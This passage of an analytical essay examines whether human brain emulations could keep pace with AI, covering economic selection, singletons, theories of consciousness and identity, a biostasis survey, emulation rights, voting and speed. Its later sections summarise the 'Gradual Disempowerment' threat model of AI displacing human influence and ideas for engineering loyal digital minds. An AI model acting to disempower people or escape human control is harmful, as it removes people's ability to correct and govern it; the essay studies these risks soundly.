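An emulation that lives on its capital has no employer to demand that it give up music. But selection also operates among owners. Suppose two emulations start with equal fortunes and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a fifth of its income on living well, so its fortune grows at 4%. After a century the spender has 38% as much as the other, and after five centuries less than 1%. The spender can still live as it likes, as long as its running cost doesn't rise faster than its fortune and the courts keep protecting it.

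Customers who want a human mind might also insist on an unedited one. They would need a reliable way to check what they were buying, and people who cared would have to keep control of enough of the world's spending. If competition changed the customers too, both human-like minds and the demand for them could disappear.

A stable division of labour is the only one of these remedies that needs no special protection for human-like minds. Hanson said in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that humans and machines are more likely to keep separate jobs if they are very different. Emulations and purpose-built AI differ a great deal, so both might find work. But the difference would have to last, and emulations would have to remain worth more at some large set of tasks than the chips they ran on. *What Will Remain for People to Do* defines AGI as the point at which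 machines do every economically useful task more productively than people. After that point, running a whole human mind would be an expensive way to do almost any job.

Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, his term for a single decision-making order strong enough to prevent unwanted competition everywhere, such as a world government or an effective treaty system. It could ban the minds that would push out human-like ones, or tax and subsidise them so that valued traits no longer put their owners at a disadvantage. Bostrom (2006) argues in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve, but that it could be good, bad or neutral.

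A singleton would have to form before emulations or AIs spread far into space, where no authority could easily reach them. It would also have to start with good values and keep them. Shulman suggests that superorganisms could help with enforcement. Rival countries could send joint teams of inspectors, restored to saved versions so often that they could not change sides or carry secrets home. The same method could keep a dictatorship in power permanently. It also relies on minds that accept deletion as part of the job, and a singleton set up to preserve human-like life might want to limit that trait.

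A singleton, like any law strong enough to protect emulations from AI, could also protect biological humans, so nobody would need to be scanned to compete.

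## Whether the emulation would be conscious, and the same person

Premise 6 contains two claims, that emulations are conscious and that they continue the lives of particular people. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is for a person tasting coffee and presumably isn't for a stone. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, just as a person's identical twin is conscious but somebody else. Engineers can do most of their work without answering either question, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave both out of their report.

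### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives the best-known argument that an emulation would be conscious. Chalmers is a functionalist about consciousness, which means he thinks it depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. He assumes that a computer can reproduce how each part of the brain responds to its inputs, and then argues from an operation much like the one in Moravec's story:

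1. Surgeons replace one of a patient's neurons with a device that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, so the patient behaves the same and reports no change.
2. The surgeons repeat this until no biological neurons remain. The patient's behaviour never changes.
3. Along the way, the patient's consciousness must disappear suddenly, fade gradually or last throughout.
4. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing one tiny part would have turned a full human consciousness into none at all. Anyone who blames a larger part has to say what happens when surgeons replace that part in ten smaller steps.
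5. If it faded, there would be a stage when the patient saw only in black and white, say, but still sincerely described the reds in a sunset. The patient would be thinking clearly and yet be badly wrong about their own experience.
6. Both outcomes are very hard to believe, so consciousness most likely lasts throughout, and the finished device is conscious.

An emulation built from slices of a dead brain would have the same organisation as that device. If organisation is all that matters for consciousness, the emulation would be conscious too.

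Step 5 is the weakest, because people can be wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. But they also walk into furniture, and their brain damage explains the mistake, whereas Chalmers's patient has no fault of that kind.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), reports a more basic objection from the philosopher Ned Block. If consciousness depends on biological material, the patient's experience would change as the devices went in, and the patient might not notice. On this view, Chalmers assumes what he is trying to prove. That seems a little harsh, since Chalmers gives a reason to find it hard to believe that the patient wouldn't notice. Still, his argument shows only that it would be very strange if functionalism were false.

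The argument also covers only perfect copies, and a real emulation would contain errors. A functionalist can answer that alcohol and tiredness change how neurons respond without ending consciousness.

### Searle and the meaning of symbols

John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can't be enough to produce a mind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The rules are so good that people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. The man understands none of it, and Searle concluded that a computer wouldn't either, because it also just follows rules for handling symbols.

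Searle applied the argument directly to brain emulation. He imagined the man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes that reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces the right answers, but Searle thought it absurd that the man or the pipes would understand Chinese.

Functionalists usually reply that the man is only one component and that the whole system understands Chinese, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands the language. It is hard to imagine how water pipes could understand anything, but Chalmers points out that nobody has any idea how a lump of cells does it either, so the gap is "just as wide in both cases".

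*Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) summarises another of Searle's arguments, that information depends on an observer while consciousness does not. A voltage in a chip counts as a 1 only because people treat it as a 1, he argues, so a program's symbols can't be what makes a machine conscious.

Functionalists reply that no observer decides which parts of a machine cause changes in which others. They need some rule like this anyway, because otherwise a bucket of water would briefly count as a brain if someone grouped its molecules in the right way. Seth describes a proposal by Derek Shiller that each part must play its role through its own causal powers. This excludes the bucket, but Shiller argues that current neural network models also fail this test and that it may be hard for other non-biological systems to pass. An emulation on ordinary chips could also fail, because each chip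 would simulate millions of neurons and no neuron would have its own piece of hardware.

### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory makes this worry about hardware precise. *Consciousness* (2014), written by the theory's proponents, starts from five features it assumes every experience has, such as being unified and definite. It then derives five requirements that a physical system must meet to be conscious. Roughly, a system is conscious if its parts together generate information beyond what they generate separately, which the theory measures with a quantity called Φ. According to the theory, heaps of sand, groups of people and networks whose signals flow only one way are not conscious.

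*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that an emulation on an ordinary computer would not be conscious, because the computer would probably break down into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure as a whole, whatever software it ran. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that this would be true even of a flawless simulation of a human brain.

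Integrated information theory allows for conscious machines. A silicon brain whose physical parts affected one another much as neurons do would be conscious in the same sense as a person. Neuromorphic chips might come closer to this, but an employer who wanted only the work would have no reason to choose them unless they were cheaper. If the theory is right, competition could fill data centres with unconscious emulations even if engineers knew how to build conscious ones.

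Functionalists can reply with a version of the replacement argument. Chalmers's surgeons could move each neuron's work to an ordinary computer connected to the brain by radio. According to integrated information theory, the patient would at some point lose consciousness while still talking to the surgeons. Supporters of the theory think consciousness depends on what a system is, not on what it does, so they accept such results.

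Critics published a different reply in 2019, the "unfolding argument", which recent work such as *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) cites. If a network with feedback loops runs for a limited time, engineers could build a larger one-way network that gives the same outputs, by turning each trip round a loop into an extra layer. The theory implies that the original network may be conscious and the unfolded one can't be, yet no experiment based on their outputs could tell them apart. The critics conclude that nobody could test the theory properly.

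This is a serious problem for integrated information theory, but it does little to support Chalmers's view. An unfolded network also has a different internal organisation from the original, so on his view the two networks could have different experiences, and nobody could detect the difference.

### Whether consciousness requires life

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He begins by objecting that the replacement argument fails at its first step because a perfect silicon neuron is impossible. Some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, so a perfect replacement would need a metabolism too. It would also have to detect nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain and passes freely through cell membranes, in an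 impractical number of places.

Seth also argues that people experience the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. He says the brain makes such guesses about the body as well as the world, because predicting the body's condition helps to keep it alive, and emotions reflect how well that is going. Even single cells work to stay alive by constantly rebuilding their own material, which computers don't do. Seth therefore doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is, and he compares an emulation to a simulated rainstorm, which gets nothing wet.

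An emulation could include nitric oxide and metabolic waste as variables, so that the simulated neurons fired when real ones would. No actual waste would build up, but the emulation would reproduce every effect of the waste on the rest of the brain. Seth can answer that reproducing the effects is not enough because the living process itself matters. He then needs to explain why a process should matter to experience apart from everything it causes in the brain, and the link he draws between emotion and bodily regulation only partly explains this.

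A contributor to *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, answers the comparison with a simulated rainstorm by asking about a simulated calculator, which really does add and multiply. The issue is therefore whether consciousness is more like rain or arithmetic. Someone replying in the same discussion says they have never seen a really compelling argument that it is like arithmetic.

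Other critics question whether consciousness requires life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and argues that anyone is very unlikely to set convincing limits on what conscious beings can be made of. Seth himself allows that something not based on carbon might count as alive.

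Seth also sees a contradiction in hoping to live on in an extremely detailed emulation. He argues that needing so much biological detail suggests something other than computation matters. But the need for detail may only mean that the brain's computation is complicated, since a program can have trillions of variables.

Seth calls biological naturalism a minority view and says he has no conclusive argument for it. Functionalism seems somewhat more likely, mainly because its opponents have to say that some physical difference matters to experience even if it changes nothing a person says, does or believes. But nobody has shown that functionalism is true, and anyone thinking of being scanned should allow for a substantial chance that the emulation would feel nothing.

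### Three cases of copying

Even if functionalism is right and the emulation is conscious, it might not be the person who was scanned. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and the same kind of experiences, but Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin.

Philosophers disagree about what keeps someone the same person over time. On the psychological view, it is the right kind of continuity in memories, intentions and character. On the bodily view, a person lasts as long as the same living brain or organism does.

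Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that once someone knows all the facts about bodily and psychological continuity, there is no further fact about whether a later person is "really" the same as an earlier one. He thought people should care about the psychological connections themselves, which he called relation R. These connections can be strong or weak, and a person can have them to several later people at once.

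The table applies these views to a man called Dave, the name Chalmers uses. In the thousand-copies case, the scan has destroyed Dave's brain.

| | Destructive scan, one emulation | Scan that leaves Dave's body alive | A thousand emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological view | Dave survives as the emulation | Two candidates qualify, so the view needs a rule for choosing | No candidate has a better claim than the others |
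| Bodily view | Dave dies | Dave survives in his body, and the emulation is someone new | Dave dies, and a thousand new people have his memories |
| Parfit's view | Dave keeps what matters, whatever name people give the emulation | Dave keeps what matters in both | Dave keeps what matters in all of them |

No real scan could leave Dave alive, but imagining one that did gives a good argument that the emulation wouldn't be Dave. If the man who was scanned survived, most people would say that he was Dave and still owned his house, and that the emulation was a copy. If the emulation isn't Dave in that case, it is hard to see how killing the man could turn it into Dave.

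A defender of the psychological view can't say that both are Dave. If the man and the emulation were each identical to Dave, they would be identical to each other, which is impossible if one is drinking coffee while the other is running in a data centre. The usual solution is that Dave survives as his closest continuer, which is the man if he is alive and the emulation if he isn't. Dave's survival then depends on what happens to somebody else, which many people find hard to accept.

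The problem is worse with a thousand copies. If only one starts, it is Dave's closest continuer and he survives, but if all thousand start, they tie and he dies. It seems absurd that he should die because too many copies worked. Some philosophers avoid this by treating a mind as something like a novel, which exists as long as any copy does. But this implies that two copies who have never met and want different things are the same person.

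Parfit's view handles copying best, but Chalmers notes that it leaves unclear which copies would have the original person's rights. If each of a thousand copies preserves what matters in Dave's survival, all of them have a good claim to his house. How such claims are settled would affect whether the copies could live on capital, since a thousand copies sharing Dave's estate would need it to be a thousand times as large as a single copy would.

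People who favour emulation also disagree about deleting copies. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some think each copy immediately becomes a distinct person, so deleting it kills someone. Others think identity consists mainly of memories, so deletion may sometimes be acceptable if the memories survive.

### Gradual replacement and survival

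Chalmers's best argument for optimism uses gradual replacement again. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. After one month the patient is surely still Dave. If the patient each month is the same person as the month before, then the patient at the end is Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say that replacing 1% of a person's brain can kill him. If the surgeons instead replaced one neuron at a time, the critic would have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill him.

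Chalmers then shortens the replacement from months to hours, minutes and seconds. If Dave survives each version, he would presumably also survive an instant replacement, which amounts to destructive scanning.

Critics can answer that survival comes in degrees, so Dave might disappear gradually without any one step killing him. Or they can say that the intermediate stages are essential to survival. Most people would say that a ship whose planks are replaced one at a time is still the same ship, but that a ship built from the same plans is a new one.

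Chalmers says his instincts favour optimism, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual replacement of the brain. Destructive scanning involves no gradual replacement, but Koene's plan to start with prostheses is closer to it.

Chalmers also imagines that engineers build an emulation from a preserved brain and later revive the brain itself. An optimist might say that the person had survived twice, while a pessimist would say that only the revived brain was the person. Chalmers suggests that people who plan to be preserved should think about this now, because it could affect the instructions they leave.

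Philosophers are closely divided on the similar question of whether a person survives when a machine replaces their body with a duplicate. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Survival was chosen by 67% of those who held a psychological view of personal identity and 12% of those who held a biological view. A 2020 survey found 35.2% for survival and 40.1% for death. The duplicate has a living human brain, which an emulation doesn't, so fewer philosophers probably think a person would survive as an emulation.

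### What people who preserve brains think

McKenzie and colleagues surveyed people who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. They invited 46 people between April and June 2025, and 22 replied, most of them researchers. They asked respondents to imagine that their whole brain had been emulated as well as possible, and to say whether this would revive them and allow their experience to continue. Respondents with no interest in biostasis for themselves could instead guess how a particular person who had signed up for it would answer.

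| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would be revival | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards revival | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean against | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not be revival | 4 | 18% |

Of the respondents, 73% at least leaned towards revival and 23% leaned against it. On average, respondents gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025.

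McKenzie and colleagues warn that these respondents are likely to be optimistic, because they chose to work in the field and some depend on it for their income. The researchers found respondents through their own networks and among the speakers at a biostasis conference. Several of the researchers also work for preservation organisations or have founded companies in the field. They note that "mostly" and "fully" should have been separate answers, and that a respondent might expect revival only if the emulation ran on special hardware.

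The results also cover only people who chose to reply. The share in favour of revival would have been 35% if all 24 people who didn't reply had leaned against it, and 87% if they had all leaned towards it. Opinion may be less favourable even among people interested in being preserved. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey of cryonicists (people who support freezing the dead for later revival) in which only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

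The survey question combined consciousness and identity, so a respondent who answered "no" could have meant that the emulation wouldn't be conscious or that it would be someone else. Working in biostasis also doesn't give respondents special knowledge of either issue, so the survey is better evidence about who might volunteer for a scan than about what would happen to them.

### Why behaviour can't settle it

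An obvious way to find out would be to ask the emulation. But a good emulation of a conscious person would say that it was conscious, whether or not it was. In terms of probability, behaviour changes the odds that an emulation is conscious as follows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(behaviour if conscious) ÷ P(behaviour if not conscious)

If an unconscious emulation would behave the same way as a conscious one, observing that behavior does not change the odds that the emulation is conscious. Chalmers says there is no "consciousness meter" to use instead, and Seth agrees that nobody has a reliable test for consciousness beyond the clear cases of humans and perhaps some other animals.

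Behaviour provides evidence about some objections. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Seth cites, expects that silicon parts would inevitably change how the brain works and how the person acts. An emulation that passed every behavioural test would be evidence against his view, but not against integrated information theory, which allows a perfect imitation with no experience.

An emulation's report of its feelings should also count for more than a chatbot's. A language model can learn to talk about its feelings from what humans have written about theirs. An emulation would say it was in pain because of the same internal processes that make a person say so. If functionalism is true, its report is good evidence that it is conscious, but a biological naturalist would say that the emulation lacks the living process behind a person's report.

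Asking the emulation whether it is the same person is no more useful. It would remember walking into the clinic and feel that it had survived, but so would a new person with copied memories. One respondent to McKenzie and colleagues observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would still be enthusiastic afterwards. A sceptic's emulation might be distressed to learn what it was. Neither reaction would show whether the original person had survived. Nor would sealed memories, though they could test whether a scan had captured someone's past.

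People would probably make up their minds about whether emulations are conscious even if the question remained unsettled. Chalmers predicts that once friends and relatives have had parts of their brains replaced and behave normally, hardly anyone will take seriously the idea that they feel nothing. Seth expects machines to give an impression of consciousness that people can't shake off even if they know better, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you measure them. Both expect people to be convinced, so widespread belief in conscious emulations would be weak evidence that they were conscious.

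### What the answers mean for competing with AI

If emulations aren't conscious, humans who build them to keep up with AI will only have built another kind of AI, and probably an expensive one. The first five premises could all hold, and emulations could work, own property and keep human habits for centuries without experiencing any of it. The one advantage is that engineers could run, edit and delete them without hurting anyone.

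If emulations are conscious but are not the people who were scanned, they would be humanity's successors, but nobody would have survived by becoming one. That might satisfy someone who cares about a lineage or about human values, much as parents can be glad that their children will outlive them. But there would be no selfish reason to be scanned, because a person who did it to avoid being left behind by AI would die and a different person would compete with AI instead.

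If emulations are conscious and do continue the people scanned, people have a personal stake in the proposal. How much they should risk for it depends on what they would give up. Let c be the chance that the emulation is conscious, s the chance that it is the same person if it is conscious, V the value to that person of life as an emulation, and L the value of the biological life they have left. Assuming the technology works, a scan is worth it for them only if

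c × s × V > L

If the emulation has a 70% chance of being conscious and a 50% chance of being the same person, the chance of surviving as a conscious emulation is 35%. Life as an emulation would then have to be nearly three times as valuable as the biological life it replaced to justify the scan. A healthy 40-year-old might reasonably refuse. Someone with a week to live has little biological life to lose, so the scan may be worth trying even at much worse odds. Someone who accepts Parfit's view would care little about whether the emulation was the same person and would mostly worry about whether it was conscious.

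The people who accepted early scans would therefore mostly be the dying and those who already believed they would survive as emulations. Their emulations would report that the procedure had worked, and biological people falling further behind AI would have a strong motive to believe them.

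## What would change in a human life, and who would control it

An emulation could be conscious and be the same person as the original, yet still have a life that nobody would choose. Premise 7 is that emulations' lives are worth living and under their own control. Agency here means control over one's own life and a share in the decisions that bind everyone.

Biological people owe much of their agency to their bodies. Nobody can duplicate a person overnight, rewrite their memories or restart them after death, and someone who dislikes where they live can leave. An emulation is a set of files on somebody's computer, so it has these protections only if laws and engineers provide them.

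### Five powers an emulation could lack

The power to refuse copying mainly protects the copy, which may wake up in a stranger's data centre with no way to call for help. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say that pirating an emulation can amount to kidnapping. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* describes a fairly optimistic world in which every copy has full legal rights and owes nothing to its creator. This conflicts with the contracts Hanson has in mind, in which an emulation agrees in advance when each of its copies will end, because a copy that owes nothing would not be bound by them. If such contracts were binding, an emulation could agree to end the life of a copy who remembers agreeing but may have changed its mind by then.

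An emulation also needs the power to inspect proposed edits to its mind and refuse them. Objecting afterwards may be impossible, because an edit that makes an emulated lawyer more loyal to her employer can also remove her wish to reverse it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of the same mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. Someone would have to keep the saved state where the employer couldn't reach it. The veto couldn't cover every change, since many 20-year-olds would reject the person they become at 50. But if it covered only deliberate edits, an employer who controlled everything the lawyer saw and heard could still change her without editing her mind.

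It is technically easy for an emulation to leave its host. A brain model of two petabytes would take about two days to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. But the emulation needs another host that can run it and money to pay for that. It also needs to know that the old host has deleted its files, and nobody can prove that no copy is left. An emulation that can't leave has to accept whatever price and conditions its host sets.

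In the world that Cold Takes describes, server owners must stop running anyone who asks to stop. Some of these people would have changed their minds a month later, which is a reason to pause them instead of deleting them. But anyone who holds a paused emulation's files can start it again, so the right to stop is worth little without a guarantee that nobody will restart an emulation without its consent. A paused emulation can't answer questions, so it would have to leave instructions beforehand, as people do in a living will, and trust strangers to follow them for centuries.

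A host could also switch an emulation off against its will. Cold Takes proposes a prepaid contract that lets the emulation run until at least 100 years after the original person's birth. For someone scanned at 50, fifty years of continuous running at $40 an hour would cost about $17.5 million, which few people could afford. The $40 rate already assumes that today's estimated cost has halved ten times.

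### Death, the body and being one of many copies

Karnofsky points out in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that emulations need not age or die. An emulation backed up every night would lose less than a day of memories in a fatal accident.

Copying could also make death far more common. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an owner can immediately replace a deleted mind with a newer, more productive one, which creates an economic incentive to delete minds often. Many emulations might have the outlook of adults but be only a few days old. They would be able to live for centuries but probably would not.

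Slate Star Codex's review of Hanson describes a worker who has a holiday every day while a thousand copies work until they are deleted that night. Each year, this adds up to 365,000 deletions and a thousand years of erased experience. Hanson compares deletion to forgetting a party, which seems fair for a copy that lasts an hour. But a copy that has run for five years has friends and plans of its own, and its earlier willingness to be deleted doesn't show that it loses nothing.

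Karnofsky also expects emulations to benefit from having no biological body. They could be free of hunger, disease and disabling pain, and programmers could make assault impossible by not transmitting the signals for a punch. According to Cold Takes, a simple virtual office would be enough for most remote work, and an emulation could operate a robot when it needed hands.

If Seth is right that emotions reflect how well the brain is regulating its body, an emulation without convincing bodily signals might feel numb or ill. Engineers would then have to simulate much of the body too. Removing the unpleasant signals would also reduce some pleasures, because part of the pleasure of dinner comes from being hungry. Shulman and Bostrom think designers could loosen such limits on pleasure for new kinds of minds. They are more cautious about changing humans. Citing the philosopher Nicholas Agar, they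 warn that radical changes could destroy personal identity or other parts of human nature that people value.

Karnofsky himself raises a more serious objection, which is that whoever controls an emulation's environment has almost unlimited control over the emulation. A programmer who can block the signals that make an emulation feel a punch can also send them all day, so the emulation's comfort depends on who has administrator access.

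People with many copies could learn a lot about themselves. In Karnofsky's example, a copy spends several years meditating, and the original takes up meditation only if she likes the result. Copies could also hear the same argument from speakers who appear to be of different races or sexes, and find out whether the speaker's appearance changes their answer. In a Slate Star Codex scenario, emulations look up how often copies of one person accept a date with copies of another.

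The same knowledge makes people easy to exploit. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experimenters could test exact copies of a mind to find its weaknesses and perfect an attack that works on every copy. An employer could try different salary offers on a thousand copies of a job applicant, delete the copies, and then offer the applicant the lowest salary that most of them had accepted.

### Childhood, work and leisure

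Cold Takes describes a scenario in which emulated couples have children by combining their minds. Nobody knows how to combine two brains whose wiring doesn't match, so raising a generic infant emulation seems more feasible. The cost would discourage people either way. Running a child for 18 years at $40 an hour would cost about $6.3 million, while a copied adult could start work the same day. Unless parents or governments paid, there would be few children, and most emulations would remember childhoods in a biological world that had since changed completely.

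An emulation that didn't age physically might still not have a long career. Hanson, as quoted by Slate Star Codex, cites research that experimental novelists do their best work between 38 and 50, and expects the vast majority of working emulations to be near the most productive age for their job. An emulation past that age would have to retire or compete with younger copies of itself.

Hanson also calculates that emulations should spend roughly a tenth of the working day on breaks, because mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by 1% for each minute of rest. Time off after work is harder to afford. If an emulated lawyer earns $50 an hour and costs $40 an hour to run, an eight-hour day earns her $400, which pays for ten hours of running time. She then has two hours for everything else, including sleep, before she has to pause until the next morning. An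 unedited human brain needs more sleep than that, so she would need savings, or an employer who used her only as a rested template for short-lived copies.

In Hanson's defence, poverty would be less unpleasant for an emulation than for a biological person. Slate Star Codex notes that a virtual world can supply penthouses and feasts for almost nothing. Poor emulations lack time rather than comforts, and they can make their money last longer by slowing down. In the review's example, full speed costs $100 a year. An emulation with $10 in a bond paying 1% could live on the interest at a thousandth of full speed, experiencing about a week every 20 years. It could continue indefinitely, but the government that promised to protect it might fall before the emulation had experienced a month.

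Employers would choose people who accept these conditions, so an emulation's acceptance is weak evidence that its life is good. Bostrom and Shulman advise against creating minds that would probably be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to exist. An emulation with plenty of capital and secure rights could have a better life than almost anyone has today. One that has to earn its running time might spend almost all its life working, so the first half of premise 7 depends heavily on premise 4.

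### Elections when anyone can copy a voter

Suppose a town of 10,000 voters is split 6,000 to 4,000 in favour of a new tax, so the opponents need 2,001 more votes to win. If each copy of an emulation can vote and has to run for only an hour to do so, 2,001 copies at $40 an hour each would cost about $80,000. Supporters of the tax could copy themselves too, and the side that spent more on computing would win.

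Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. If a woman makes 99 copies, each of the 100 gets a hundredth of a vote, so copying gains her no extra voting power. This works well for copies that last a day, but badly for copies that have lived apart for 30 years and disagree about everything, because each still has only a hundredth of a vote, while a biological couple's children each get a full vote at 18.

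If the law gave every copy a full vote after 18 years, a party with enough money could manufacture voters and wait. If the law counted subjective years, copies running at 1,000 times human speed would be eligible in under a week. Stolen copies are another problem. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might limit the political power of copies made illegally, to remove the incentive to make them, but this would also penalise the victims.

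Governments could limit the copying of emulations. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine. States would probably restrict this, for instance by setting quotas or requiring parents to deposit enough money for the child's needs, because otherwise no welfare system could survive. The same limits on emulations would protect a universal basic income, which would shrink towards nothing if people could create new recipients at will. The limits also seem fair, because they would apply to anyone with the ability to copy, including biological people if they had it.

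A vote is also worthless if someone can cancel the result. Karnofsky describes a ruler who programs a virtual world to reset itself and its citizens' minds to an earlier state whenever someone else is about to take power. The citizens might hold the same election many times without knowing it. A free society could use the same method to make its bill of rights permanent, but Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, particularly ones that remove the will to reverse them.

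### When a day outside is 2.7 years inside

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, while one day passes outside. That speed looks out of reach on current hardware, and even five times human speed is optimistic. But the table shows how quickly the difference between time inside and outside the emulation would matter.

| Time outside | At 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
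|---|---|---|
| A one-hour meeting | 5 hours | 42 days |
| A day | 5 days | 2.7 years |
| A week's notice of a new law | 5 weeks | 19 years |
| A four-year term of office | 20 years | 4,000 years |

A city council might have five biological members and five emulations that run at 1,000 times human speed. If the mayor circulated a draft law on Monday for a vote on Tuesday, the emulations would have 2.7 subjective years to research it, negotiate with one another and prepare hundreds of amendments, while the biological members would have an evening. The emulations would also have a reason to complain about delays, because they would experience each day a biological colleague spent considering a question as 2.7 years. They would probably settle most matters among themselves and treat the meeting as a formality.

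The council could require its emulated members to run at human speed during debates. They could still use fast copies to prepare between meetings, so the rule would have to cover their advisers too. The biological members could reduce their disadvantage by getting equally fast help from AI, but they would be voting on advice they had no time to check.

Emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans might argue that they deserve more votes, because they would live under a bad law for 1,000 subjective years for every calendar year it lasted. But people with more money could buy more speed, so giving votes in proportion to subjective time would in effect let them buy votes. Giving each registered person one vote per election avoids this, but it leaves fast emulations living for centuries under laws they have no chance to change.

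Speed also affects everyone's safety. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened at their usual rate but on a digital timescale, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. At one upheaval per century of subjective time, a society running at 1,000 times human speed would have one every 36.5 days, or about 800 during an 80-year biological life. A fast society may have upheavals at a different subjective rate, but it would need to be vastly more stable than any existing country to be safe to live alongside.

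### What happens to people who stay biological

Biological people could lose their influence even if nobody attacked them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how AI could cause this, in an argument with roughly four steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and cooperation.
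2. AI replaces people wherever it is more competitive, and firms or states that keep people in charge fall behind.
3. The systems then have less reason to serve people, who also have less money and power with which to correct them.
4. Losses in one system weaken the others, until people can no longer reverse the process.

A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI to oil states, which can ignore much of their population. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces doesn't need their consent.

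Redistribution would help people pay their bills but might weaken them politically. If AI does the work and the state distributes the income, citizens depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but gradually lose influence over decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't get enough land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

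*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. People who saw this happening might interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would succeed, because companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence governments and public opinion, and a country that holds back may lose out to others. Their argument shows how people could lose influence without anyone planning it, but not how likely that is.

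Kulveit and colleagues mention emulations only when they summarise Hanson's book. By their reasoning, emulations could slow the loss of human influence if they did work that states and firms couldn't do without. A government that depended on emulated officials and soldiers would have to keep them reasonably content, and an emulated soldier with an ordinary conscience could refuse an order. But this depends on emulations staying competitive with AI, which seems unlikely for most work, and on the government not filling its army with copies of one obedient soldier.

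Emulations could also represent slower people. Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other remedies, AI delegates that would argue faithfully for a person's interests while keeping up with faster competitors. An emulation of that person would be an excellent delegate, but scanning kills the original, so people who stay biological would have to rely on an emulated relative or on elected emulations.

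Biological people would therefore have to hope that emulations stay loyal to them. Cold Takes expects emulations to become the dominant political and military force because of their numbers and speed, and says they would probably decide what biological people's lives are like. Emulations could do nearly everything that states now need biological citizens to do, so they would hasten the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, at least for biological citizens. Rule by emulations might still suit biological people better than rule by AI, since emulations would remember having had bodies and families. That advantage depends on premise 5 and would shrink as the memories got older.

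Agar argues that humans have a moral reason, at least from their own point of view, to oppose creating posthumans with greater moral status, power or capacity for well-being. Shulman and Bostrom explain the underlying worry that such beings could have a stronger claim than humans to almost everything. An unedited emulation of an ordinary person is not a posthuman in this sense, but many emulations could have a similar effect. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month can run ten emulations for a year, it is hard to justify giving it to the human.

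*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse a single being's stronger claim with the combined claim of many beings. No single emulation would have a stronger claim to that energy than a biological person has, so limits on copying would do much to protect human incomes.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise in which humans keep a small share of resources. If digital minds made the world rich enough, humans might be at least 90% as well off with 0.01% of all resources as with everything. That share could pay for excellent lives, but it would clearly leave humans relatively disempowered, because the owners of the other 99.99% could end the arrangement. To guard against this, they suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement.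 They think choosing a new AI's preferences may be acceptable because its builders have to give it some preferences anyway. An emulation already has the preferences of the person scanned, so this defence wouldn't cover editing emulations to be loyal to biological people.

### Safeguards and who would enforce them

Safeguards would have to begin with animals, because researchers will emulate mice before people. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg as saying that pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves "the same cruel impulse" as pinching a real one's. On this principle, a laboratory that would give a mouse a painkiller should give an emulated mouse the equivalent. The analogy is harder to apply to a faulty emulation, which might suffer in ways that no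 real mouse does and be unable to show it.

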